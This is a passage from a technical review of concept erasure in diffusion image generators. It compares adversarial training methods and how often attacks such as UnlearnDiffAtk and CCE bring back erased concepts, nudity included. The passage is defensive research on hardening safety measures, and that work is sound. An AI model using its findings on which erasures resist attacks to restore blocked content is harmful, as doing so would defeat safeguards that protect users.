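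*VisualErase* makes a more controlled comparison, also without adversarial training. It varies only which denoiser weights it trains to erase Van Gogh's style, and it applies its loss both with the prompt and with a blank prompt. Self-attention layers, which let different parts of the image influence one another, receive no text directly.

| Weights trained | Number of weights | ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk | Recovered by text-free audit | FID |
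|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 million | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
| All cross-attention | 44.0 million | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 49.6 million | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| All attention | 93.5 million | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 million | 0% | 0% | 14.4 |

The original model's FID is 14.0. Training the smallest set of weights gives the worst FID, so training fewer weights doesn't necessarily preserve quality. It also gives by far the highest recovery in the audit. Text enters the denoiser through the keys and values, which may have to change drastically to meet a loss that also covers images made without text. The smaller differences in ASR are only one to three images out of 50.

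These results suggest that adversarial training of the denoiser should include the self-attention layers. The benefit may not carry over to AdvUnlearn, whose loss acts only through prompts.

### Newer generators

SDXL has two text encoders, and Flux combines two text encoders with a transformer in place of the U-Net. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, tested AdvUnlearn on both models, and it performed poorly:

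| Model | Erased | ASR, original | ASR, ESD | ASR, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Ten objects at once | 97.6% | 88.3% | 75.6% |
| SDXL | Nudity | 96.8% | 85.6% | 72.4% |
| Flux | Ten objects at once | 98.7% | 94.5% | 84.8% |
| Flux | Nudity | 98.5% | 95.8% | 85.7% |

All these rates are for UnlearnDiffAtk. For the ten objects, AdvUnlearn also worsened FID from 11.92 to 15.39 on SDXL and from 11.05 to 14.36 on Flux.

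Even without an attack, on ordinary prompts, a classifier still recognised the erased objects in 69.32% of images from SDXL after AdvUnlearn training, compared with 87.23% for the original model. Erasing ten objects at once may explain part of this, since AdvUnlearn was designed to erase one concept at a time, but the nudity results are almost as bad.

Deng and colleagues used the official code for each method but don't explain how they adapted AdvUnlearn to the new models. If they trained only one of the text encoders, the other could still have passed on the concept's name. They also propose a competing method, so their results are weak evidence that encoder training can't work on these models.

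Their audit suggests that the concept also survives inside these models. They add noise to a picture of the concept and have the erased model finish the image without text. After AdvUnlearn, a classifier's average confidence that the result still showed nudity was 0.72 on SDXL and 0.68 on Flux. They give no score for the unedited models, so it is hard to tell how much AdvUnlearn removed. Their other audit score is unusable as described, because they define it as similarity to the original picture but treat a high value as a sign of removal.

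Xiang and colleagues found clearer evidence in PixArt, another generator with a transformer denoiser. After ESD had erased parachutes, ordinary prompts produced none in 50 attempts, but the text-free audit recovered 42. This shows that erasure can block a prompt without removing the ability in models other than U-Nets, although the test involved no adversarial training.

The evidence that the text encoder is the best part to train therefore comes from Stable Diffusion 1.x and its derivatives. On SDXL or Flux, a developer would first have to compare training one text encoder with training both, a comparison Deng and colleagues did not make.

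## Choosing how strongly to attack during training

AdvUnlearn uses most of its computing time to search for adversarial prompts. A developer can shorten the search by taking fewer attack steps or by reusing the same noisy latent throughout. In the published comparisons, these weaker attacks took much less time but did little to improve the quality of unrelated images.

### Thirty attack steps or one

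Zhang and colleagues tried replacing AdvUnlearn's 30 attack steps with a single step of the fast gradient sign method, a shortcut from image classification. It starts from a random vector $\delta_0$ and computes

$$\delta=\delta_0-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta,\,c_e+\delta_0)\big)$$

where $+$ means placing the vector before the concept's prompt and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function discards the size of each gradient value, so every coordinate moves by exactly $\alpha$, up or down.

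| Attack steps | ASR | FID | Seconds per iteration | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.13% | 19.34 | 78.57 | 21.8 hours |
| 1 | 28.87% | 19.92 | 12.13 | 3.4 hours |

The weaker attack did not produce better images. Its FID is slightly worse, though a difference of 0.58 between two single runs means little. Zhang and colleagues give no CLIP score for the one-step version.

The gap in ASR is also uncertain. The two rates correspond to 30 and 41 prompts out of 142, a total inferred by arithmetic. *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) gives that total some support, since its nudity test uses 142 prompts from the same I2P collection. The gap is 7.7 percentage points. If the two results came from separate sets of prompts, the 95% margin would be about 10 points, so chance could explain the gap. A paired test is more sensitive and would find a significant difference if the one-step model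 had resisted no more than seven of the attacks that beat the 30-step model, but the published figures don't show how far the failures overlap.

Going from one attack step to 30 adds 66.4 seconds per iteration, or about 2.3 seconds per extra step. The model update and everything else take nearly 10 seconds, so cutting the steps from 30 to one makes training only 6.5 times faster. If every step takes the same time, an iteration with ten steps would take about 33 seconds.

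One-step training is well suited to tuning. Raising the retention weight from 0.1 to 0.7 changed ASR by 23 points, three times as much as changing the number of attack steps did, and six one-step runs use less compute than one 30-step run. A developer could choose the weight and the retain set with one-step runs, then train the final model with 30 steps. This assumes that the same settings are best for one-step and 30-step training, which nobody has checked.

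A run with no attack steps, training on a random vector placed before the prompt, would also show how much of the robustness comes from the search and how much from the variety of prompts.

### Where the perturbation enters the prompt

Zhang and colleagues placed the adversarial vector before the concept's prompt, and also tried replacing the prompt with the vector and adding the vector to the prompt's token embeddings. The last row of the table comes from their test of the retention weight, and the first three rows presumably use the default weight of 0.3.

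| Placement | Retention weight | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 0.3 | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| Replacing the prompt | 0.3 | 36.63% | 19.39 | 0.298 |
| Added to the prompt | 0.3 | 45.07% | 19.60 | 0.299 |
| Before the prompt | 0.7 | 36.63% | – | 0.300 |

Placing the vector first gives by far the lowest ASR at the default retention weight, but also the lowest CLIP score. Most of its advantage disappears when the CLIP scores are similar. With a weight of 0.7, it has the same ASR as replacement at the default weight and almost the same CLIP score. Its ASR is still 8 points lower than that of addition, but with only 142 prompts, that gap could be due to chance. Placement therefore acts partly like the retention weight, trading robustness for quality.

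The test may also favour this placement. UnlearnDiffAtk also puts its optimised tokens before the prompt, so the model trains against the same form of attack that is used to test it. Testing with an attack that inserts tokens elsewhere would make the comparison fairer.

### RACE and the single time step

Kim and colleagues reduce the cost of the search in a different way. Their method, RACE, starts from weights that ESD has already erased and continues to train the denoiser. Each iteration picks a random time step $t$ and partly denoises a random latent to that point under the concept's prompt. The search then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ to the text encoder's output $c$:

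$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.1}\;\big\lVert n-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c+\delta)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $n$ is the sampled noise, and the constraint keeps every value of $\delta$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The search starts from a random $\delta$ and takes ten sign steps of 0.025, clipping any value that leaves this range. The outer step then trains the model to output ESD's usual target when it receives $c+\delta$.

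The "single time step" in RACE is a point in the denoising process, not a single attack step. Kim and colleagues train for 3,000 iterations to erase styles or explicit content and 2,000 to erase objects. At 10 attack steps per iteration, erasing nudity takes 30,000 attack steps, the same number as in AdvUnlearn.

The justification comes from using a diffusion model as a classifier. Given a noised picture and several captions, the model tends to predict the noise most accurately with the caption that fits, and one time step is often enough to identify that caption. A perturbation that lowers the prediction error should therefore make the erased model recognise the concept again. When Kim and colleagues attacked an ESD model at one time step, it generated nudity again, and did so more often for time steps above 500, where the latent is noisier.

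RACE makes ESD more robust for every concept they tested, but FID gets worse each time:

| Erased concept | ASR, ESD → RACE | FID, ESD → RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% → 4% | 19.16 → 20.65 |
| Nudity | 80% → 47% | 18.88 → 25.16 |
| Violence | 79% → 68% | 21.55 → 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 85% → 80% | 21.50 → 24.87 |
| Church | 68% → 38% | 19.68 → 23.92 |
| Golf ball | 16% → 6% | 20.64 → 25.38 |
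| Parachute | 60% → 38% | 19.72 → 26.42 |

The ASRs are for UnlearnDiffAtk, and the FIDs use 5,000 images. Quality drops least when the target is Van Gogh's style, perhaps because ESD trains only the cross-attention layers for styles. RACE also makes the model worse at generating other objects. When parachutes were the target, a classifier recognised other objects in 41% of RACE's images, compared with 57% of ESD's.

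The nudity result is close to that of ESD with only AdvUnlearn's inner attack added (ASR 43.48%, FID 26.48), although the two attacks use different losses and numbers of steps and perturb the prompt in different places. This suggests that the details of the attack matter less than the lack of any protection for other content.

Penalising weight changes provides little of that protection and makes attacks more likely to succeed. When Kim and colleagues added such a penalty, FID improved only from 25.16 to 24.42, while ASR rose from 47% to 62%. Widening the erasure to "nude", "nsfw" and "bare" lowered ASR by only one point and raised FID to 30.97.

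Using the adversarial prompt only in the trained model's input, and keeping the original prompt in ESD's target, gives an FID of 25.16, compared with 33.12 when both use the adversarial prompt. It also reduces nudity on ordinary test prompts from 8% to 5% and adds no computing time. These results support the reading of AdvUnlearn's loss in which only the trained model receives the adversarial prompt.

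The permitted size of the perturbation might also affect image quality. Kim and colleagues say a limit of 0.2 could harm it, but when they compare limits, they report only how often the attack succeeds.

### S-GRACE and the number of samples

The attack loss is an average over time steps and random noise, so a search that uses few samples of either estimates it poorly. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that AdvUnlearn draws a new noisy latent at every attack step, while RACE keeps the same one for the whole search. The paper compares both approaches with a search that uses ten samples per step. It attacks partly erased ESD models with each and measures how well the resulting images match the concept. Averaged over three concepts, the CLIP score was 0.262 with ten samples per step, 0.250 with a new sample at each step and 0.238 with the same sample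 throughout.

S-GRACE, the method proposed in the paper, keeps the single sample and adds a term that holds the adversarial embedding $c_{\mathrm{adv}}$ close to the concept's meaning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}=\big\lVert n-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c_{\mathrm{adv}})\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\big(1-\cos(\mathcal{T}(c_e),\mathcal{T}(c_{\mathrm{adv}}))\big)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is a frozen copy of the original text encoder. The extra term raises the CLIP score of the single-sample search to 0.247, but this gain is somewhat circular because both the term and the score are based on similarity in a CLIP space. The term helps much less on a second measure, similarity to the images that the full search finds. It raises that similarity from 0.606 to 0.614, while using a new sample at each step gives 0.644.

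A full run has four rounds. Each round finds eight adversarial embeddings in ten attack steps apiece, then trains the text encoder for 50 steps, with 16 related prompts to protect other content. The results for nudity are good, and the run is very short:

| Method | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, CCE | FID | CLIP score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 57.75% | 15.04 | 0.293 | 1,170 |
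| RACE | 47.00% | 71.13% | 16.05 | 0.294 | 72 |
| S-GRACE | 12.68% | 59.86% | 15.01 | 0.294 | 4 |

S-GRACE matches AdvUnlearn on quality. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds on 12 fewer prompts against S-GRACE, a difference close to the limit of what chance could produce, and S-GRACE is no more robust to CCE. For all four objects in the paper, AdvUnlearn's FID is better by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

Most of the speed does not come from the guidance. S-GRACE makes only 200 model updates, and its erasure loss compares text vectors, so those updates never run the denoiser. The times do show why AdvUnlearn's search is so slow. Dividing each method's search time by its number of attack steps gives about 2.4 seconds for AdvUnlearn and 0.2 seconds for both RACE and S-GRACE. A new latent at every step requires another partial run of the denoiser, which probably accounts for most of the difference. (The paper counts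 1,000 adversarial embeddings for RACE, although Kim and colleagues trained for 2,000 or 3,000 iterations, so 72 minutes may be too low for a full run.)

Varying $\lambda$ shows that a weak attack can leave quality intact by failing to erase the concept:

| Setting | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance ($\lambda=0$) | 73.94% | 13.36 | 0.312 |
| Default ($\lambda=0.1$) | 12.68% | 15.01 | 0.294 |
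| Strong guidance ($\lambda=0.5$) | 37.32% | 11.98 | 0.310 |
| Default, 16 embeddings per round | 11.97% | 15.96 | 0.292 |

Without guidance, the model draws other things nearly as well as the original but is nearly as vulnerable to attack as ESD. Doubling the number of embeddings stopped only one more attack and made both quality scores slightly worse. The FID of 11.98 is better than the original model's 14.05, so CLIP score is the safer measure of quality here.

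A longer search can't make up for a poor description of the concept. S-GRACE still has an ASR of 73.47% for illegal activity, and its adversarial embeddings for that concept and for violence drifted away from the target in every round. Kim and colleagues found that "violence" and "illegal act" match the harmful test images less well than "nudity" does, and RACE gained least on those two concepts. By contrast, S-GRACE had almost removed churches and Van Gogh's style after two rounds, so the later searches found little, and a developer could probably have stopped early.

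### Choosing the starting noise

Whether an erased concept appears also depends on the random latent from which generation starts. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, gave erased models 200 nudity prompts with a fixed starting latent, kept the prompts that produced no nudity, and reran them with 20 other random latents. Nudity appeared in 7% of the new images for ESD and 12% for Receler. The prompts and latents were not optimised, so an ASR measured with one latent per prompt can miss failures that would occur in ordinary use.

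Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, changes which starting noises the erasure loss uses. At each update, the current model generates images from 20 random starts under the concept's prompt, and a classifier gives each image a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1 for the presence of the concept. The weight for each start is

$$w_i=\frac{a_i}{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}a_j+10^{-4}}$$

The method keeps the four starts with the largest weights, adds noise to their images, and applies the usual erasure loss multiplied by $w_i$. If four images score 0.9 and the other 16 score zero, the average is 0.18 and each of the four gets a weight of about 5, so training concentrates on the starts that still produce the concept.

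Komaei Koma and colleagues added this sampling to four existing methods. ACE, the only one not discussed so far, also applies its erasure loss to predictions made without a prompt.

| Method | Nudity in 4,000 images | FID | CLIP score, related prompts | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 → 201 | 18.49 → 18.32 | 0.221 → 0.223 | 70.7% → 71.5% |
| ACE | 491 → 60 | 18.45 → 18.97 | 0.236 → 0.243 | 78.6% → 79.1% |
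| Adversarial preservation | 1,142 → 638 | 16.70 → 17.75 | 0.236 → 0.234 | 75.6% → 76.8% |
| Receler | 693 → 326 | 18.66 → 17.27 | 0.237 → 0.244 | 72.5% → 79.9% |

The last column comes from a separate test that erased objects. The CLIP scores are for prompts close to the erased content, such as "a person" in place of "a nude person", so they measure retention where damage is most likely.

Erasure of nudity improves for all four methods. FID improves for two and worsens for two, but recognition of other objects rises for every method, as does retention in a test on ten artistic styles. The gain is largest for Receler, the only method that trains against adversarial prompts. Object erasure weakens for three methods, by at most 1.1 points. Komaei Koma and colleagues also report that the UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeds less often.

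The retention gain may come simply from making fewer model updates. The adaptive runs needed far fewer than the standard ones, which would by itself do less damage to other content. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of better sampling. Each adaptive update also takes more compute, because the model has to generate 20 complete images first.

### Where to spend the budget

A developer should first keep the adversarial prompt out of the erasure target, which improved RACE's FID by 8 points with no tradeoff. Adding attack steps is a lower priority because, in the only direct comparison, it required much more computation, with an uncertain gain in robustness and no clear effect on quality. Placement, guidance strength and the number of embeddings affect both quality and robustness, so a fair comparison requires adjusting the retention weight until the quality scores match.

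None of the four studies changed only the range of time steps, or only whether the search reuses one latent throughout, while keeping the rest of training the same. They also did not measure how the size limit on the perturbation affects images, or combine Adaptive Noise Sampling with AdvUnlearn. Testing latent reuse is the most promising of these experiments because, if RACE's time per step carried over, AdvUnlearn could keep all 30 attack steps and finish an iteration in 15 to 20 seconds instead of 79.

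## Ordering the stages of training

Adversarial training has to find prompts that defeat the erasure and change the weights in response, but the order of these steps can vary. AdvUnlearn alternates between them, updating the model once after every search. RACE starts from a model already erased with ESD and then hardens it. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) searches first, discards the weights that the search produced, and erases the concept once at the end. The resulting model resists one strong attack far better than AdvUnlearn does, but the paper's experiments suggest that a new erasure target contributes more to this than the order.

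### What each order leaves in the weights

A finished model differs from the original by the sum of the updates it has kept. If $u(c_t^*)$ is the update made against the adversarial prompt of iteration $t$, the three orders leave

$$\Delta_{\text{alternate}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(c_t^*),\qquad \Delta_{\text{erase first}}=\Delta_{\text{ESD}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(c_t^*),\qquad \Delta_{\text{search first}}=\sum_{t=1}^{S}u'(q_t)$$

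where $\Delta_{\text{ESD}}$ is the change from the initial erasure, $q_t$ is a prompt from a saved list and $u'$ is an update in the final stage.

With alternation, a later update may make an earlier one unnecessary, but the earlier one stays in the weights unless the retention loss happens to reverse it. The advantage of alternation is that the search always attacks the current model.

The adversarial search is more useful after the concept has been erased. In the original model, the plain prompt already produces the concept, so an attack that starts there has almost nothing to find. After ESD, each search looks for inputs that still produce the concept. But hardening the model against those inputs lowers image quality further, on top of any loss caused by ESD, as RACE's worse FIDs showed.

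Searching first keeps only the updates of the final stage. This doesn't guarantee a smaller total change, because a demanding final loss could move the weights just as far. It also means that nobody attacks the final model during training. The method relies on prompts found with earlier versions of the model to cover the weaknesses of the last one. (A schedule can also vary the strength of retention over time, as AEGIS does, without changing the order.)

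### Alternation in closed form

RECE is a very fast form of alternation. As *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025), a study of backdoor attacks on erasure, describes it, RECE alternates between finding an embedding that restores the concept and editing the weights with UCE's formula. UCE changes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers so that the erased concept's vector $c$ produces the output that a harmless vector used to produce. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, then ask which vector makes the edited matrices behave as the original ones did for $c$:

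$$c'=\arg\min_{v}\;\sum_i\big\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}v-W_i^{\text{old}}c\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_2^2$$

The search for $c'$ also has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient steps. RECE erases $c'$ from the edited matrices with UCE's formula, then repeats the process. It uses three rounds for nudity and one for an artist's style, and the whole procedure takes about three seconds.

The penalty $\lambda$ limits how much the edits accumulate. Suppose the matrix is a single number, which the first edit cut from 1 to 0.1, and $c=1$. Without the penalty, the search returns $c'=10$, since $0.1\times10$ restores the original output. With $\lambda=0.1$, it returns about 0.91. Gong and colleagues prove that erasing a vector of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so they use the penalty to keep $c'$ short and the next edit mild. The shorter vector is also a weaker attack, because it restores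 only 9% of the original output. The penalty therefore acts much like a retention weight. In example images, the model had trouble drawing unrelated things when the penalty was removed.

On the 4,703 I2P prompts, a detector found 66 exposed body parts in RECE's images, 186 in UCE's and 646 in the original model's. The extra rounds raised FID from 1.82 to 2.82 and lowered CLIP score from 0.313 to 0.310. (Gong and colleagues compute FID against the original model's images, so these values aren't comparable with the FIDs of 14 to 20 in other papers.)

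The rounds also improve robustness. In Srivatsan and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds on 70.52% of nudity prompts against UCE and 53.08% against RECE. For the embedding attack CCE, the success rate falls from 70.52% to 46.31%. About half the attacks therefore still work after a few quick edits.

### STEREO's search stage

STEREO also begins by alternating between erasure and attack, but in long blocks. Each round starts by freezing a copy of the current denoiser. The denoiser then trains for 200 updates to move its prediction away from the concept, with the frozen copy supplying the target. Its weights are then fixed while textual inversion, the technique behind CCE, runs for 3,000 steps to find an embedding that brings the concept back. This search uses images of the concept that the original model generated. The next round erases the new embedding too.

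Srivatsan and colleagues erased "church" together with its synonyms, which would be an easier source of prompts. The model stopped responding to those words, but CCE still recovered churches. They show this only in example images.

STEREO's search stage is unusually destructive because of the frozen copy it uses to compute targets. AdvUnlearn and RACE compute their targets from the original model, but STEREO copies a model that earlier rounds have already edited, so any damage to that model becomes part of the next target. During nudity erasure, FID rose from 13.37 after the first round to 50.32 by the last, and CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.228.

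Srivatsan and colleagues therefore discard these weights and start the second stage from the original denoiser, keeping the plain prompt and two adversarial embeddings.

### A target made by subtraction

The second stage uses anchor prompts, which describe the concept in a setting. For a parachute, an anchor could be "parachute in the sky". The original model shows how this anchor changes the predicted noise, and how the adversarial prompts change it. Subtracting the second change from the first should remove the parachute and leave the sky. At the published guidance strength, and leaving out a step that rescales part of each difference, the target is

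$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)+\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big]-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid p_i^*)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big]$$

where $a$ is the anchor and $p_1^*,\dots,p_K^*$ are the adversarial prompts. Averaging over the adversarial prompts keeps the subtraction about as strong as the anchor, however many there are. In each update, the model in training receives one prompt from the saved list at random, and a gradient step moves its prediction towards $\hat\epsilon$.

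GPT-4 writes 200 anchors for each concept, and some suit the subtraction better than others. Subtracting Van Gogh from "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh" should leave sunflowers in no particular style. But one anchor for the tench, a freshwater fish, describes its smooth skin, so subtracting the fish leaves almost no background to preserve.

STEREO's target also contains the adversarial embeddings, although the search fitted them to edited models and they may affect the original model differently. RACE had a much worse FID when its target contained the adversarial prompt. Subtracting only the plain word in STEREO's target would be an easy variation to test.

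### Results against the other methods

Srivatsan and colleagues use 95 nudity prompts and three attacks. Ring-A-Bell builds its prompts without access to the erased model, while the other two use the model's weights.

| Method | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | ASR, CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% | 14.13 | 0.313 |
| ESD | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% | 14.49 | 0.313 |
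| RACE | 30.68% | 11.57% | 83.15% | 20.28 | 0.286 |
| RECE | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% | 14.90 | 0.309 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% | 15.84 | 0.293 |
| STEREO | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 | 0.302 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO resist the first two attacks about equally well, but CCE succeeds on about 63 of the 95 prompts against AdvUnlearn and four against STEREO. STEREO's quality scores are also slightly better.

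STEREO, however, trained against the same kind of attack as CCE, with different example pictures, and AdvUnlearn did not. That training can't fully explain STEREO's resistance to CCE, because the model at the end of its search stage had also trained against this kind of attack, and CCE still succeeded on 54.73% of prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk is a fairer comparison of the two methods, and STEREO has no advantage on it.

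STEREO also does more damage than AdvUnlearn when the concept is a style or an object:

| Erased concept | Method | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | AdvUnlearn | 4% | 51.8% | 14.45 | 0.310 |
| Van Gogh's style | STEREO | 0% | 17.0% | 16.19 | 0.308 |
| Tench | AdvUnlearn | 2% | 91.0% | 14.70 | 0.309 |
| Tench | STEREO | 0% | 9.8% | 16.49 | 0.306 |

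For these two concepts, the choice between the methods depends on whether the developer expects attacks through embeddings. A company that accepts only typed prompts would gain little from STEREO and lose some output quality.

The count of exposed body parts on I2P is another reason for caution. The detector found nine in STEREO's images, compared with 743 in the original model's and 111 in MACE's. But it also counts bare feet, which fell from 63 to zero with STEREO and to 39 with MACE. Feet are harmless, so their disappearance may mean that the model now avoids drawing people, or at least barefoot ones. Testing it with prompts for clothed people would show whether it does.

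### What the ablations credit

Srivatsan and colleagues also ran the second stage with other targets, using the same saved prompts and again starting from the original weights. One variant used ESD's target, and another used the target from Concept Ablation, which maps each prompt to a chosen replacement concept.

| Nudity model | ASR, CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the search stage | 54.73% | 50.32 | 0.228 |
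| Restart, ESD target | 35.78% | 38.06 | 0.263 |
| Restart, Concept Ablation target | 86.31% | 19.85 | 0.299 |
| Restart, anchor target (STEREO) | 4.21% | 15.70 | 0.302 |

(Their table of stages prints 15.07 for the last FID. Their other tables give 15.70, which also matches the average they report, so two digits probably changed places.)

The last three models have the same order of stages, but CCE's success rate ranges from 4% to 86% of prompts across them and FID ranges from 16 to 38, so searching first isn't enough to produce a good model.

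The first two rows come closest to testing the order of the stages, since both models use a loss that pushes away from the concept. Restarting improves FID by 12 points, and the anchor target improves it by another 22. By this count, the restart accounts for about a third of the total improvement in FID and in ASR under CCE, and nearly half of the improvement in CLIP score. These shares are uncertain because other features of the second stage could explain part of the difference: a learning rate four times as high, a single pass of 200 updates and a target taken from the original model.

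Two further experiments varied the ingredients of the second stage:

| Adversarial prompts | Anchors | ASR, CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 46.31% | 11.58 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 200 | 8.42% | 13.09 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 200 | 4.21% | 15.70 | 0.302 |
| 2 | 100 | 17.89% | 16.23 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 5 | 32.63% | 16.62 | 0.296 |
| 2 | 1 | 41.05% | 17.28 | 0.298 |

(The first three rows presumably use the default of 200 anchors.)

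With no adversarial prompts, the method needs no search stage, so there is no order to choose. The anchor target alone still brings CCE down to 46.31%, from 86.31% for ESD. The first adversarial prompt lowers it to 8.42%, which is good evidence that the search is worth running. A second prompt doesn't lower CLIP score, but it stops only four more attacks and raises FID by 2.6 points, so a developer could reasonably stop after one.

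The number of anchors matters about as much. Going from one anchor to 200 reduces the attack's success rate by 37 points and slightly improves both quality scores. Srivatsan and colleagues attribute the quality gain to the variety of backgrounds, since a single anchor forces the model towards a single scene. It is less clear why the same variety should block an embedding attack, but perhaps a fixed scene gives the attack one consistent response to undo.

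### Re-tests of STEREO

The comparison by Miksa and colleagues gives the same figures under CCE as the STEREO paper, 4.21% for STEREO and 66.31% for AdvUnlearn, but this is almost certainly not independent confirmation. All seven of their rows for existing models match the STEREO paper to the last digit, including the suspiciously identical quality scores for ESD and UCE. They appear to have measured only their own method and copied the other results.

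*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* provides an independent test of STEREO. Chatthee, Sompong and their co-authors ran STEREO's official code and measured quality with CMMD, which compares two sets of images using their CLIP features. The reference set was the original model's images for 5,000 COCO captions, so a low value means that the erased model's images are still similar to the original's.

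| Nudity model | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, CCE | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| Push-pull anchoring | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

STEREO remains robust in this test. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 92% of prompts against ESD, which suggests that the prompts were harder here, but on only 8% against STEREO. STEREO's retention looks far worse than before, with a CMMD ten times ESD's.

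The two papers measure quality differently. Srivatsan and colleagues must have computed FID against photographs, because the original model itself scores 14.13. Their FID can therefore miss changes from the original model that CMMD detects.

A difference in set-up might also contribute. Chatthee and colleagues erased "naked person". For baselines that need retained concepts, they used a generic anchor instead. They don't say whether this affected STEREO's 200 anchor prompts. It probably didn't, because CCE should have succeeded on about 40% of prompts with a single anchor, but it succeeded on only 4%. Although their paper promotes a competing method, their result agrees with STEREO's poor scores in Wang and colleagues' neighbour test.

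Chatthee and colleagues blame STEREO's final objective for the damage and regard the search as a separate, reusable module. They didn't combine that search with their own objective, which would have tested the claim. They tested SUMA, another method that searches for adversarial prompts and then erases them. Their version of SUMA follows STEREO's code for the search but uses a different second stage, and UnlearnDiffAtk defeats it on 83% of prompts, compared with 8% for STEREO. This is further evidence that the order alone doesn't make a model robust.

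### A test that would credit the order

A fair test would keep the loss, the trained layers, the retained data, the learning rate and the attacks the same, and change only the order. Four runs would be enough to separate the main possibilities:

| Run | Start of the final stage | Prompts in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate throughout | Original weights | New search at every update |
| Erase, then harden | Weights after plain erasure | New search at every update |
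| Search, restart, erase | Original weights | Saved list |
| Search, continue, erase | Weights after the search | Saved list |

The last run shows whether restarting matters. If its results match the third run's, the benefit comes from keeping a list of prompts, and discarding the weights is unnecessary.

All four runs need the same total of attack steps and model updates, including the updates that a restart discards, since those also use compute. The third run then keeps fewer updates than the others, which could preserve quality regardless of the order. An extra alternating run with only as many updates as the third run keeps would test this. The developer should then adjust the retention weight until the runs have equal quality, and compare robustness over several random seeds. At least one test attack should be of a different kind from the one used in training.

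The papers that introduced STEREO, AdvUnlearn, Receler and RACE don't contain such a comparison, and neither does the re-test by Chatthee and colleagues, though another paper may. Saha and colleagues and *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compare several of these methods under the same attacks, but the methods differ in target, trained layers and retention as well as order.

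A method can also have two stages without using adversarial training. TRCE (2025) first edits the cross-attention layers so that harmful prompts lead to similar but safe content, then fine-tunes the model to steer the early denoising steps towards safe images. Neither stage searches for adversarial prompts. *ActErase* (2026) tests TRCE and STEREO under the same four attacks, but a difference between their results would be weak evidence about when to search for such prompts.

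Whatever the result of such a test, searching first has the practical advantage that a developer who saves the prompts can try several targets or sets of anchors without repeating the search. On one RTX 4090, STEREO's search took 34 minutes and its final stage took eight. AdvUnlearn's one-step variant took 147 minutes on the same card and has to start again after every change.

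## Choosing the erasure target and handling conflicting gradients

The erasure target determines what an erased model draws when a prompt names the erased concept. In STEREO's final stage, changing only the target raised the CCE attack's success rate from 4% to 86%. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) describes two common targets. One is an anchor, a similar but acceptable concept, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". The other is a null concept, which makes the model draw as if it had no prompt. ESD's target lies beyond the null concept, in the direction away from the erased concept.

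Developers normally fix the erasure target before training. AdvAnchor and AEGIS search for it instead, and AEGIS also corrects the gradient when erasure and retention conflict.

### What makes a good replacement

In *AdvAnchor*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared many anchors for the same erased concepts. They asked ChatGPT for each concept's closest type, least similar type and parent class. They also tried adding the same long sentence to the concept's prompt and the anchor's, and using whole descriptions as anchors. Training runs with identical settings varied noticeably, so they averaged three runs per concept.

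The more closely an anchor resembled the erased concept, the better the model preserved everything else. A longer shared sentence also helped. The best results usually came from descriptions that kept the features the anchor shares with the concept but left out those that define the concept. For a garbage truck, such a description might mention a large road vehicle with a cab, but not a rear loader.

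A target chosen to protect other content can leave the erased concept easy to recover. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui et al., 2025) proposes AGE, which selects a separate target for each erased concept to limit side effects. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model with nudity erased by AGE has an FID of 16.79, almost the same as the original model's 16.70. But the UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeds on 90.14% of prompts against AGE, compared with 73.24% against ESD.

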